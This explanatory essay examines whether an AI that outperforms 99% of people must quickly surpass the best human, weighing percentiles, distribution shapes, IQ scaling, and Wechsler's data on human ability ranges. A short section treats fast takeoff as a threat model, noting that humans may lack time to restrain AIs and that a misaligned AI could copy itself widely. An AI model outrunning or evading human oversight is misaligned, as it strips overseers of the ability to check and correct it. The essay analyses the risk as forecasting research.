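# Whether an AI that exceeds 99% of humans must quickly exceed all humans

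## The claim and the argument for it

Researchers often judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with people, for example by whether it plays Go better than most club players or outscores most candidates in a law examination. Some writers on the risks of AI argue that human abilities span a narrow band, so a system that beats almost everyone is already near the top and will soon beat the best person alive. Whether this forecast is sound depends on three quantities that people easily confuse: how far the best human is above nearly everyone else, how much AI development is needed to cover that distance, and how long that development takes.

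Put as strongly as possible, the claim is that once an AI performs a mental task better than 99% of people, very little development separates it from the best human at that task, and it will overtake that human within weeks or months, whatever the task and whatever the method of building the AI. The short interval is supposed to follow from facts about human beings, which stay the same from one kind of AI to the next. The argument has four premises:

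1. Human abilities lie close together on any scale that does not take humans as its measure.
2. The 99th percentile therefore lies close to the best human.
3. A short distance in ability takes little AI development.
4. Nothing slows AI development when it reaches the human level.

If all four hold, AI soon passes the best human. The last step is simple arithmetic about the crossing time, which is the time between the first AI to reach one human level on a task and the first to reach a stated higher level:

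crossing time = distance in ability × development per unit of distance ÷ development per year

Premises 1 and 2 make the distance small, premise 3 limits the development needed per unit of distance, and premise 4 keeps the yearly pace from dropping. The argument can fail if even one premise is false. A large distance takes only months to cover if a single larger training run is enough, but a tiny one can take a decade if it depends on an idea nobody has had. The distinction between performance and development effort comes from *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on the course of AI. The project defines effort loosely as the difficulty of building a machine that reaches a given level, and gives no formal unit.

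### Percentiles and reference populations

"Better than 99% of people" means little unless we know which people. A percentile is the share of a group that a performer beats, and that group is the reference population. In chess, for example, most adults play rarely or never, and many do not know the rules, so a player who beats 99% of all adults may be an ordinary club player. That player regularly loses to stronger club members, has almost no chance against a professional, and might rank near the middle of rated tournament players.

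The choice of comparison group also changes how many people the AI still has to pass. The top one per cent of five billion adults is 50 million people, while the top one per cent of a profession with 10,000 members is 100. AI Impacts also points out that people who work in a demanding field are usually above average at it, so reaching a given percentile takes much more skill among specialists than among everybody.

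*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) similarly complains that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rarely specify what level of human intelligence a machine has to exceed, though the candidates go all the way up to the smartest human who ever lived. The narrow-band argument has the same problem. It relies on what all human brains share, so it doesn't single out any profession or pool of contestants. If it works at all, it should work for the widest reference population. But the claim is hardest to believe for that population, because the supposedly short distance then includes the gap between an ordinary club player and the world champion.

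### The line from mouse to Einstein

The best-known picture behind premise 1 comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In lectures, he often drew the scale of intelligence as it appears in everyday life, a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. This looks like the whole range to people because they deal socially only with other people. He then proposed a different line that starts with a mouse and a chimpanzee, puts the village idiot and Einstein next to each other a little further along, and continues far to the right.

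He puts the two men side by side because their brains have similar anatomy. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, though there may be some minor genetic differences between the men. He calls the distance between them "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Either man's brain differs far more in design from a chimpanzee's.

Yudkowsky wanted the line to correct people's idea of where the top of the intelligence scale is. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky answered that the right-hand side belongs to things like a Jupiter Brain, a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. He wrote that Einstein did physics with a brain that evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who got the meat, and that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers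 without paper. He argued that much better designs ought to be possible, but conceded that his examples of superior minds came from science fiction and were not evidence. The post gives no dates for AI or rate of progress, and the line has no units.

People have taken two claims from this drawing. The first is that ability far beyond Einstein's is possible. The second is that AI will need very little time to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. Neither claim implies the other, since AI could reach Einstein's level slowly even if far greater ability is possible, or quickly even if little more is possible. Only the second claim bears on whether an AI that beats 99% of people must soon beat everyone.

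Yudkowsky also made the claim about time, in a book chapter from the same period as the post. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes the passage. He imagines an "AI arrow" creeping up the scale of intelligence, past mice and chimpanzees, while observers go on calling AI dumb because it cannot speak fluently or write scientific papers. The arrow then crosses from below the village idiot to above Einstein in "one month or some similarly short period". Observers see a sudden jump even if the arrow does not speed up, because their own scale gives so much of its length to the differences between people. In 2025, Yudkowsky said that he had underestimated the distance between these two human levels.

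Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, illustrated the idea with dates in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). If AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, a forecaster who spaces the levels evenly will expect it to reach an average person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. If Yudkowsky is right, Alexander wrote, then for all anyone knows AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. The one-day gap is illustrative. The average person is near the 50th percentile, so an AI that had already passed 99% of people would have less far to go. Alexander used the example to question the argument. He had once found it very convincing, but AI Impacts had gathered evidence that game-playing programs improved slowly, and he was looking for a way to reconcile the two.

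Readers sometimes confuse this argument with another that reaches the same conclusion. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), also by Alexander, describes a "fast takeoff", in which progress hits a critical mass somewhere around human level and then accelerates. The narrow-band argument holds that the range of human ability is so small that AI would cross it quickly even at a constant speed. Either claim could be false while the other is true, so evidence that the human range is wide would not show that AI must cross it slowly.

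### What supports the premises

Premise 1 needs a scale that treats humans as one species among many, and Alexander's paraphrase lists several: the amount of evolutionary work behind a difference, the number of neurons, measurable differences in brain structure, and performance on tasks. Yudkowsky's case looks strongest on the evolutionary measure, since the changes that separate humans from chimpanzees took millions of years. The brain-size figures Alexander looked at are more ambiguous. The encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five units against two).

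Variation among humans is even harder to place. Alexander cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. He gives an upper figure of 500 for a chimpanzee, which is 550 below the smallest brain in the sample. On this crude measure, the human range is nearly as wide as the gap between humans and chimpanzees. But brain volume only weakly predicts ability among humans. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts its correlation with measured IQ at around 0.3. The figures therefore do not refute premise 1, but they make it hard to maintain that *any* scale without a human bias will place people close together.

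Alexander then sketched a scale that would do the opposite. Mice score 10 on it, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. The village idiot still far outclasses the chimpanzee, as everybody agrees he should, but the chimpanzee is only a tenth of the way to Einstein. An AI project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee could, with steady progress, need about fifty more to pass Einstein. Alexander found the idea shocking but could not rule it out. His scale and Yudkowsky's line put the same creatures in the same order and differ only in the spacing, which neither man had measured.

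Premise 2 follows from premise 1, because if the whole range from the village idiot to Einstein is short, the part above the 99th percentile is shorter. But premise 2 could be true even if premise 1 is false. Much of the evidence that AI Impacts collects against the narrow band concerns the whole human range, or the bottom of it. On most tasks, according to this evidence, some people can do almost nothing, and the rest are spread between them and the champions. Even if this is so, the last one per cent could still be a short step, so a critic of the 99% claim has to measure the top of the range separately.

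"Close" in premise 2 also means close relative to the whole range below, so covering the remaining distance could still take a while. If AI had taken seventy years of steady progress to get from nothing to the 99th percentile, a remaining distance one-twentieth as long would take another three and a half years. That is short compared with the history of the field, but much longer than Yudkowsky's month.

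Premise 3 seems to me the weakest in the argument as people usually state it, because "distance" means something different there than in the earlier premises.

Distance means a difference between brain designs in premise 1, a difference in performance in premise 2, and an amount of engineering work in premise 3. AI Impacts accepts that human brains are nearly identical compared with other possible brains, and that this might suggest little engineering separates a mediocre mind from an excellent one, but it gives reasons for doubt. Runners have almost the same bodies, yet the worst are far slower than the best. Brain-dead people often have a cognitive architecture very similar to that of healthy people, yet nobody would infer that an engineer who could match a dead brain was close to matching a living one. Harmful mutations would also create differences among people, however hard it was to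 improve on the brain. Similar design is therefore poor evidence of how much work an AI developer still has to do.

Premise 4 has more support, at least in that nobody has identified a barrier at the human level. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that human abilities are far from a hard limit, since the brain has tight constraints on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory that machines need not share. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the point to insight and creativity, and finds no principled reason why AI could not overtake even Einstein or the self-taught Indian mathematician Ramanujan. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* is sceptical of runaway growth, but its main reason, that human intelligence is nothing special, also supports the premise. If that is right, progress is no more likely to stall at the human level than to accelerate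 there.

These arguments establish that AI can pass the best human, but not how long it takes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) states that once AI systems reach human level at a task, they tend to outcompete people quickly, as happened in Go. This is a better kind of argument than the one from brain anatomy, because anyone can check it task by task. However, the measured time depends heavily on the starting point, since "human level" in Go could mean a beginner, a strong amateur or a professional.

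### Why the length of the interval matters

Businesses and governments have strong reasons to use an AI that outperforms 99% of people at valuable work. Once an AI outperforms everyone, no single person can match its work, and in many fields no single person can reliably check it. The time between these two stages is a period of warning, when many people gain experience with capable systems and see how they fail, and the best specialists can still catch errors that other users miss. Researchers can also test safeguards while experts' knowledge of the systems still exceeds the systems' competence in the experts' field.

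If the crossing took a day or a month, almost none of this could happen. Legislatures rarely pass a law within a month, and few laboratories could finish a serious study of one system before a much stronger one replaced it. Alexander called such a jump disorienting, and dangerous if the AI's goals were poorly aligned with human ones. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if AI can grow in capability on a timescale that seems fast to humans, strategies that rely on people reacting to AIs and restraining them are unlikely to work in the long run. He attributed the fast growth to AI improving itself, but a narrow human band would leave people just as little time to react. If the crossing took five or ten years, developers and governments could learn from several generations of systems, provided they used the time.

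The interval is an imperfect measure of how much warning people would have, because an AI may become dangerous before it passes the best human. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* notes that an AI could copy itself without limit. A million copies of a system at the 99th percentile might do things that no single genius could, even if the genius were still better than each copy.

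## How far the best human stands above the 99th percentile

Premise 2 is that the 99th percentile is close to the best human. Whether this is true depends largely on the scale used to measure performance. AI Impacts concedes that no good global measure of mental performance exists, so there is no correct scale to use. An AI that beats 99% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people at some task still has 82 million people to pass, and its distance from the best of them can look tiny or enormous depending on the scale.

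### Percentiles, standard deviations and rarity

Percentiles rank people but don't measure how much better one is than another. An AI at the 99th percentile is about one percentile point below the best human, and that gap would be the same whether the best human were slightly better than the runner-up or a thousand times better.

The AI looks less impressive when measured in standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, one person in 100 is more than 2.33 SD above the median. The best person should be at 6.33 SD, a level that only one person in 8.2 billion exceeds. The AI has therefore covered about 37% of the distance from the median person to the best one, and it has 4 SD to go. A defender of premise 2 could fairly measure from the worst performer instead, who is 6.33 SD below the median. By that measure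 the AI has covered 68% of the human range, with nearly a third left.

Rarity can be measured in powers of ten. Everyone reaches step 0, one person in ten reaches step 1, and one in 100 reaches step 2, where the AI is. The best of 8.2 billion people is at step 9.9, because 8.2 billion is about 10^9.9, so the AI is a fifth of the way there. This is a lower share than on the bell curve because each further SD increases rarity by a larger factor than the one before. Rarity increases by a factor of 17 between 2 and 3 SD, from one person in 44 to one in 741, and by a factor of 290 between 5 and 6 SD, from one in 3.5 million to one in a billion.

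All of these figures describe the same AI and the same people. They don't measure how much better the champion performs, because one standard deviation could correspond to a few milliseconds or a tenfold difference in output.

### How many times better

"Twice as good" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, one with a true zero, such as milliseconds or the number of words remembered. To convert standard deviations into ratios, we also need to know the shape of the distribution in those units.

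Suppose first that performance is lognormal, the skewed shape that arises when many independent factors multiply. Each SD then multiplies performance by the same amount. Suppose also that a person 3 SD above the median performs 2.5 times as well as a person 3 SD below, which is in line with the two- to threefold spans that psychologists have found for several abilities they can measure in absolute units. Six equal multiplications make 2.5, so each one adds about 16.5%. The best person is four further multiplications above the AI:

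best ÷ 99th percentile = 2.5^((6.33 − 2.33) ÷ 6) ≈ 1.8

The champion is 80% better than the AI. That is a real gap, but it would hardly surprise someone who believes that human abilities fall within a narrow band.

A power law gives a completely different answer. Under a power law, the share of people above a given level falls by a fixed factor each time the level doubles. The exponent sets the factor: with an exponent of 3, one-eighth as many people reach twice the level, and with an exponent of 2, one-quarter as many do. (Some writers quote the exponent of the density curve, which is higher by one.) The best person is 82 million times rarer than a person at the 99th percentile, so the formula only has to convert that rarity into a ratio of performance:

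best ÷ 99th percentile = 82,000,000^(1 ÷ exponent)

The cube root of 82 million is about 430 and the square root about 9,000. An AI that beats 99% of people might therefore still have to improve several hundredfold or several thousandfold to match the best human. Whether real achievement is spread like this depends on the field and on whether the measure is ability or output.

Under a power law, the best person's level also depends partly on luck. If we drew many populations of 8.2 billion from a power law with exponent 2, the best person in the middle half of the draws would be 7,700 to 17,000 times above the 99th percentile. With a bell curve, the same range would be only about 6.3 to 6.5 SD above the mean. A forecaster who knew the power law exactly could therefore still be off by a factor of two about the level an AI has to reach.

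### A smaller field

The gap between the 99th percentile and the best human is smaller when the reference population is small. Among 1,000 specialists, the best is about 3.1 SD above the median on the specialists' own bell curve, so an AI at their 99th percentile is 75% of the way from the median specialist to the best.

| Measure | 8.2 billion people | 1,000 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the top one per cent | 82 million | 10 |
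| 99th percentile and best, in SD | 2.33 and 6.33 | 2.33 and 3.09 |
| 99th percentile and best, in powers of ten of rarity | 2 and 9.9 | 2 and 3 |
| Best ÷ 99th percentile, lognormal | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Best ÷ 99th percentile, power law with exponent 3 | 430 | 2.2 |
| Best ÷ 99th percentile, power law with exponent 2 | 9,000 | 3.2 |

The right-hand column assumes that the specialists differ among themselves as widely as people in general do, which is doubtful. If they were the 1,000 best people in the world at the task, an AI that beat 99% of them would be level with the tenth-best. On a bell curve for the whole world, that person is 5.97 SD above the mean, less than 0.4 SD below the champion. So premise 2 seems much more plausible for an AI that beats 99% of a small elite than for one that beats 99% of everybody.

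Smaller changes in the comparison population matter less. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. If this group were half of humanity and included everyone who is good at the task, its 99th percentile would be the world's 99.5th, which is 2.58 SD above the mean instead of 2.33. An AI at that level would be roughly 3.75 SD below the best human instead of 4.

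### Why IQ points cannot give a ratio

People often use IQ to estimate how many times cleverer the best person is than the average. One commenter in an online discussion put the cleverest human at "a little over 2x" the average, by adding 6.4 standard deviations of 15 points each to the average IQ of 100. The total is 196, so the ratio is actually a little under two. A larger problem is that the IQ scale has no true zero, so dividing one score by another doesn't show how many times cleverer one person is.

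An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others, not how much intelligence they have. Test publishers rank the people in a sample by raw score, then assign points so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 means that a person scored higher than about 98% of the sample. It does not mean that the person reasons 30% better than average, and nobody knows what percentage would be right.

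The ratio is arbitrary because it depends on the scoring convention. Psychologists also report T-scores, which have an average of 50 and an SD of 10. The same cleverest human has a T-score of 114, which is 2.3 times the average. On a scale with an average of zero, the ratio is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. The IQ ratio also gives absurd results at the low end. The lowest scorer among 8.2 billion people would have an IQ of about 5, so the average person would be 20 times as intelligent as the lowest scorer but about half as intelligent as the highest.

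Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, use temperature to explain the difference between scales that support ratios and scales that don't. Kelvin supports ratios because it starts at absolute zero, but Celsius does not. A day at 20°C is 3.5% hotter in kelvins than a day at 10°C, not twice as hot.

Chess ratings have the same weakness. A world champion at 2,800 on the Elo scale, which rates players from their results against each other, is not 3.5 times as good as a beginner at 800. But differences in Elo are meaningful, because each 400 points of lead multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten. The champion's 2,000-point lead over the beginner makes that ratio 100,000 to 1. A player rated 1,800 is halfway between them in points, but this player's ratio against the beginner is only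 316 to 1, or 0.3% of the champion's. Both measures are accurate, so a forecaster has to decide whether AI progress follows the points or the ratio before judging how far the player has come.

A more promising way to get a ratio is to start from something countable. In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tickybob (2025) started from neurons. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation (SD) of up to 17% of the average, and brain volume, a rough stand-in for neuron count, accounts for perhaps 5% of the variance in test performance. tickybob calculates that neuron counts would have to vary 4.47 times as widely, with an SD of 76%, to account for all of the variance. The cleverest of ten billion people, at 6.5 SD above the average, would then have an "effective neuron count"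 5.9 times the median. A language model with six times as many parameters needs about 36 times as much computation to train well, so the distance from the median to a historic genius is about 1.5 OOMs of computation.

The gap is even smaller when measured from the 99th percentile. A person at that level would have 2.8 times the median number of effective neurons. The genius would have about twice as many as that person, and the difference in computation would be about two-thirds of an order of magnitude. If this were right, premises 2 and 3 would both be well supported.

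But the bell curve cannot be right here, because with an SD of 76%, the 9% of people more than 1.3 SD below the median would have fewer than zero neurons. A commenter under the post pointed out that the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Factors that add up produce a bell curve, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another, but factors that multiply produce a lognormal curve. With a lognormal curve and the same SD, the genius has about 80 times the median count instead of six, and about 17 times the count at the 99th percentile. tickybob replied that intelligence tests produce nearly bell-shaped results, which would suggest that the factors add. Another commenter answered that publishers shape the scores that way on purpose. The post's author called the calculation a toy model, and it is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on one untested assumption.

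### Questions calibrated on the world's population

Another approach sets the units by how many people can answer a question. Zhou and colleagues rate test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A question at level 0 makes no demand of that kind, and one at level 5 or above makes a very high demand. For the knowledge scales, the researchers treated the levels roughly as elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. They looked at how many people attain each level of education and concluded that about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions one level up. They extended this rule of thumb to the other scales.

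An AI system's score on the same scales is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the method. This has an advantage over a percentage of correct answers, because the same model can score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a hard one.

If the tenfold rule holds, the levels work much like the scale of rarity described above. But the tenfold figure was only a rule of thumb. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) set out to replace it with a separate factor for each ability, which they call the base. If the base is 10, one-tenth as many people can answer a question one level higher.

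The researchers gathered questions with known human success rates from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, from the 2009 survey;
- TIMSS, which tests mathematics and science at about ages 10 and 14;
- ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests whose original sample had nearly 97,000 participants, about three-quarters of them in the United States;
- a two-minute reasoning test from UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older British adults;
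- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 people in Britain and the United States had answered.

None of these samples represents humanity, so the researchers asked five language models to estimate what share of all living people would answer each question correctly under similar conditions, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and ill health. They gave each model the question, a description of the people who had taken the test, and the share who had answered correctly. In one PISA example, 19% of the students could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace. The researchers wrote each prompt in 27 versions to check that the result did not depend on the wording.

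They used these estimates to calculate how rare a correct answer would be in the world population. For each ability, they kept only the questions on which no other ability was rated higher, averaged the rarity at each level, and fitted a straight line. A steep line means that the share of people who can answer correctly falls quickly as the demand rises, so the base is large.

"Volume", which reflects how long a competent person needs to read and complete a task, had the largest base, at about 32. Attention had a base of 17, knowledge about 5, quantitative reasoning 1.7 and spatial reasoning about 1.3. One more level of volume would therefore leave only one person in 32 still able to answer, while one more level of spatial reasoning would leave nearly four in five.

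Among the top one per cent of people, the same rarity therefore corresponds to very different amounts of added difficulty. With a base of 10, going from one person in 100 to one in 8.2 billion takes about 8 levels. With the fitted bases, it takes about 5 levels of volume but 11 of knowledge. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any champion's ability, because the calculation extends the lines far past level 5, where the ratings stop.

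The reliability of the bases depends mostly on how accurate the language models' guesses are. Romero and colleagues tested the guesses where they knew the answer, by giving the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asking for the rate of the whole sample. On ICAR the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 6.8 points for assuming that the whole sample did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS the models were off by 12 to 16 points, and the same assumption by about 13. The models' guesses were also a less accurate guide to the questions' order of difficulty than the subgroup's own results.

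The errors on TIMSS followed a cultural pattern. The correlation between the estimates and the true rates was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02, no better than guessing, in a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Most people live outside the English-speaking world, so this is a serious weakness in an estimate for all of humanity. The researchers also had no results from a true world sample to check the estimates against. Some of the lines fit poorly, and the one for understanding other people's minds sloped the wrong way, probably because there were too few hard questions.

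The reference population is everyone alive, including babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make "human level" easier for an AI to meet than it would be with a sample of healthy, educated adults.

The sources also provide little evidence about the range above the 99th percentile, which the 99% claim depends on. School tests contain few questions that only one adult in 1,000 could answer, and a sample of 189 people is too small to measure a success rate between zero and half a per cent. Even level 5 at the original base of 10 reaches only one person in 100,000. About 82,000 people in the world are at least that rare, and no question in the set was designed to measure the further 4.9 powers of ten in rarity between that level and the best person alive.

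## Reaction time, memory span and other abilities measured in absolute units

The lognormal example above assumed that the best of about 1,000 people was 2.5 times as good as the worst, which made the best person in the world only 1.8 times as good as someone at the 99th percentile. Spans of this size come from *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) by David Wechsler, the psychologist who later devised the Wechsler intelligence tests. His ratios are the best evidence that top performers are only modestly better than ordinary ones.

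### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler wanted to know how much the most able person differs from the least able. He took usable measurements from about ninety major studies, with samples ranging from about 200 people to nearly 100,000. Many of the traits were physical, such as the height of 96,239 American soldiers, the arm span of 1,241 English women, pulse rate and kidney weight. The abilities he included were mostly simple: tapping, stringing discs, running 60 metres, sorting cards, memory span and fitting shapes into a board.

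For each trait he ranked people from lowest to highest and divided the value for the 999th person in every 1,000 by the value for the 2nd. He left out the first and last person because extreme cases are prone to error. He avoided the standard deviation because hardly any of his data followed a bell curve. The psychologist William Stephenson, in a review with the same title as the book, *The Range of Human Capacities*, accepted the method as unorthodox but sound for the purpose. The second column below gives ratios from his review. The third gives their square roots, which would be the ratio of the 999th person's value to the middle person's if the ratio between the middle person and the 2nd were the same.

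| Trait | 999th ÷ 2nd of 1,000 | 999th ÷ middle person |
|---|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Calcium in blood | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Height | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 | 1.36 |
| High jump | 2.02 | 1.42 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| Body weight | 2.44 | 1.56 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 | 1.95 |

The gap to the top is smaller in the third column than in the second, and smaller still when measured from the 99th percentile. If card-sorting speed is lognormal, the 999th person sorts only about 10% faster than someone who beats 99% of the group. On the substitution test, which has the widest range in the table, the difference is about 15%.

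Some years before the book, Wechsler had suggested that people differ at most by a factor of *e*, about 2.718. Stephenson teased him for this, and the ratio for the substitution test exceeds this limit. Stephenson also noted that more ratios than chance would predict fell near 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, each 1.26 times the one before, but he doubted whether the pattern was real.

A constant doesn't explain why a limit exists. The writer and independent researcher Gwern Branwen, whose forum comment introduced many readers to Wechsler's figures, is surprised that the span is so often two- to threefold when it could have been 10- or 100-fold. He takes it as a sign that people are "stamped out from the same mold". He guesses that the cause is a mix of normal variation, evolution and mutation load (the harmful mutations each person carries), but he is still waiting for someone to derive the number.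 Physiology partly explains the limit, at least for reaction time.

### Why reaction times bunch together

Simple reaction time is the shortest time a person needs to respond to a signal, such as pressing a button when a light appears. In *Clocking the Mind* (2006), the psychologist Arthur Jensen valued such measurements because milliseconds form a ratio scale, so researchers can compare a group's spread with its average.

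*The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* reports a mean of 238 milliseconds (ms) and an SD of 28 ms on a modern version of the test, given to people aged 18 to 82. On a bell curve with these values, someone 3 SD slower than average takes 322 ms and someone 3 SD faster takes 154 ms. The ratio is 2.1, which fits Wechsler's rule well. Compared with the person who takes 154 ms, the average person takes 1.5 times as long, and someone at the 99th percentile, who takes 173 ms, is only 12% slower. The span among young adults may be narrower, because the sample includes people in their eighties and Wechsler placed the peak of human ability between about 20 and 35.

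Older data give similar averages. In the 19th century, the English scientist Francis Galton timed thousands of visitors to his laboratory, and Johnson (1985) analysed the records of 4,849 males and 1,639 females. Galton reported times below 190 ms for young people. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, attribute part of the longer modern times to hardware and software delays. Woodley of Menie, te Nijenhuis and Murphy (2015), in *The Victorians were still faster than us*, disagree that equipment accounts for the slowing. They point out that Galton kept the fastest of three attempts, and they use a corrected average of 208.5 ms. This dispute over whether people have become slower hardly affects the human range, since even 190 and 238 ms differ by a factor of only 1.25.

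Laboratory reaction times are much slower than the 20 to 100 ms in which, according to Branwen's comment, everyone reacts to a bright light, however quick their reflexes. A time of 100 ms would be nearly 5 SD faster than the average, and 20 ms is hardly possible, because a visual signal takes about 20 to 40 ms just to reach the brain's central processing, according to an encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG). The correction helps his argument, though, because the measured range is only about twofold, while his figures imply a fivefold one.

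The speed of nerve signals partly determines the minimum human reaction time. Jensen recounts that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz measured this speed in the mid-19th century by stimulating a person's skin at the toe, the thigh or the jaw and timing how long the person took to press a telegraph key. Reactions took longer when the signal came from the toe because it had further to travel. Helmholtz divided the extra distance by the extra time and got a speed of 50 to 100 metres per second. Later measurements range from 0.5 to 90 metres per second, depending mainly on the thickness of the nerve fibre and its insulation.

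A command travelling at 50 metres per second takes about 20 ms to cover the metre or so from the brain to the finger. Adding the visual delay gives 40 to 60 ms, not counting the time the brain needs for processing or the muscle needs to move. Practice can make people more attentive and more consistent, but it can't shorten the distance the command has to travel.

Because of this floor, a bell curve is also a poor guide to the very fastest people. It would put the fastest of 8.2 billion people 6.33 SD from the average, with a reaction time of 61 ms, which would leave almost no time for the brain and muscles to act. Athletics officials count a reaction to the starting gun in under 100 ms as a false start. If 100 ms is roughly the limit for reactions to light as well, the fastest person alive is at most 1.7 times as fast as someone at the 99th percentile. Premise 2 is well supported for reaction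 time.

Decisions add time to this minimum. *Human information processing in complex networks* (2019) reports experiments in which people pressed the keys indicated by a sequence of prompts on a screen. Their reactions slowed by 32 ms for each additional bit of information in the next prompt, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. Choosing among eight equally likely keys involves three bits, so it takes about 96 ms longer than pressing a key that is certain to come next. As a task demands more of this processing, the fixed delays make up a smaller share of the total time, so there is more room for people to differ.

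### Memory span, reading and typing

Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat, forwards or backwards, after hearing them once. Branwen puts the average backward span at about 4.5 digits and suspects the SD is below one digit, though he cites no sample for either figure. If the SD were a full digit, a person at the 99th percentile would manage 6.8 digits and one 3 SD above average would manage 7.5, or 1.7 times the average, so backward span looks like another of Wechsler's narrow traits.

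But people can train their memory span, and Branwen notes that mnemonists, who practise memorising as a skill, reach spans of hundreds of digits. Two hundred digits is about 30 times the span at the 99th percentile. Mnemonists typically turn groups of digits into images or familiar facts, so they have far fewer items to hold in mind. Runners and people taking reaction-time tests have no comparable way around the limits of nerve and muscle.

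So whether premise 2 holds for digit span depends on whether the reference population includes anyone who has trained. A sample of 1,000 ordinary adults would probably contain no mnemonist, and a researcher who measured only them would put the human limit at seven or eight digits. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer criticises Wechsler's book for treating "capacity" as a synonym for "ability", which hides this problem. Turkheimer says that the capacity of a car's boot is how many suitcases it can hold, while ability in Wechsler's sense is how many are in it now. Wechsler's ratios compare how well people perform when tested, and the spread of what they could achieve with training may be quite different.

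Reading and typing also seem to have common limits. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimated how fast people process information in different activities. For typing, they count only what changes the text, which includes the choice of key but not how hard it is hit. A typist at 120 words a minute produces about ten characters a second, and if each character of predictable English carries about one bit, the rate is about 10 bits per second. The survey finds rates of that order for movement, perception and memory too, although these use different senses and muscles.

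*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) notes that the figure of 10 bits is contested. It gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, above which comprehension suffers, and about 39 for speech in 17 languages. Languages that are spoken faster don't convey more information per second, because each syllable carries less. These figures suggest that human throughput has a ceiling, but they compare activities and languages rather than individuals, so they don't show how far the best reader or typist is above the median.

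### How far the ratios can be trusted

Stephenson agreed that people differ less than they imagine, but he thought Wechsler could have found much wider ranges if he had looked further. He cited an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 applicants a year. The 2nd and 999th people in 1,000 scored 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He argued that testing a wider range of people could push the ratio into the hundreds, because the weakest would rarely finish a single question in the time allowed.

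A defender of Wechsler can answer that such scores depend on which questions the examiner includes. If the examiner adds 100 questions that everybody can answer, the same two people score 150 and 500, and the ratio falls to 3.3. If the examiner instead removes 40 easy questions that both people got right, they score 10 and 360, and the ratio rises to 36. A millisecond doesn't depend on the examiner in this way, so it is reasonable to limit ratios to traits with physical units.

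This reply is a good reason to leave chess and mathematics out of the table. It doesn't show that people have similar ability at either, since a trait can vary a little or a lot even if ratios between people's scores aren't meaningful.

Physical units don't completely settle where to put zero, either. If we subtract the unavoidable 100 ms from the reaction times above, the slow person takes 222 ms and the fast person 54 ms, and the ratio rises from 2.1 to 4.1. Researchers have good reasons to subtract such times. To isolate how long people take to detect the light, the test in *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* subtracts the time needed to press the mouse button. Both ratios are correct, but the larger one describes the part of the task in which people can differ.

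Two entries, body temperature and IQ, should not be in the table. Wechsler's ratio of 1.04 for body temperature must come from a thermometer scale with an arbitrary zero, because in kelvins it would mean a span from about 31 to 43°C. The ratio in kelvins is below 1.01. The IQ entry has a similar fault. Testers in the 1930s often calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age, but a year of mental growth is not a fixed quantity like a centimetre.

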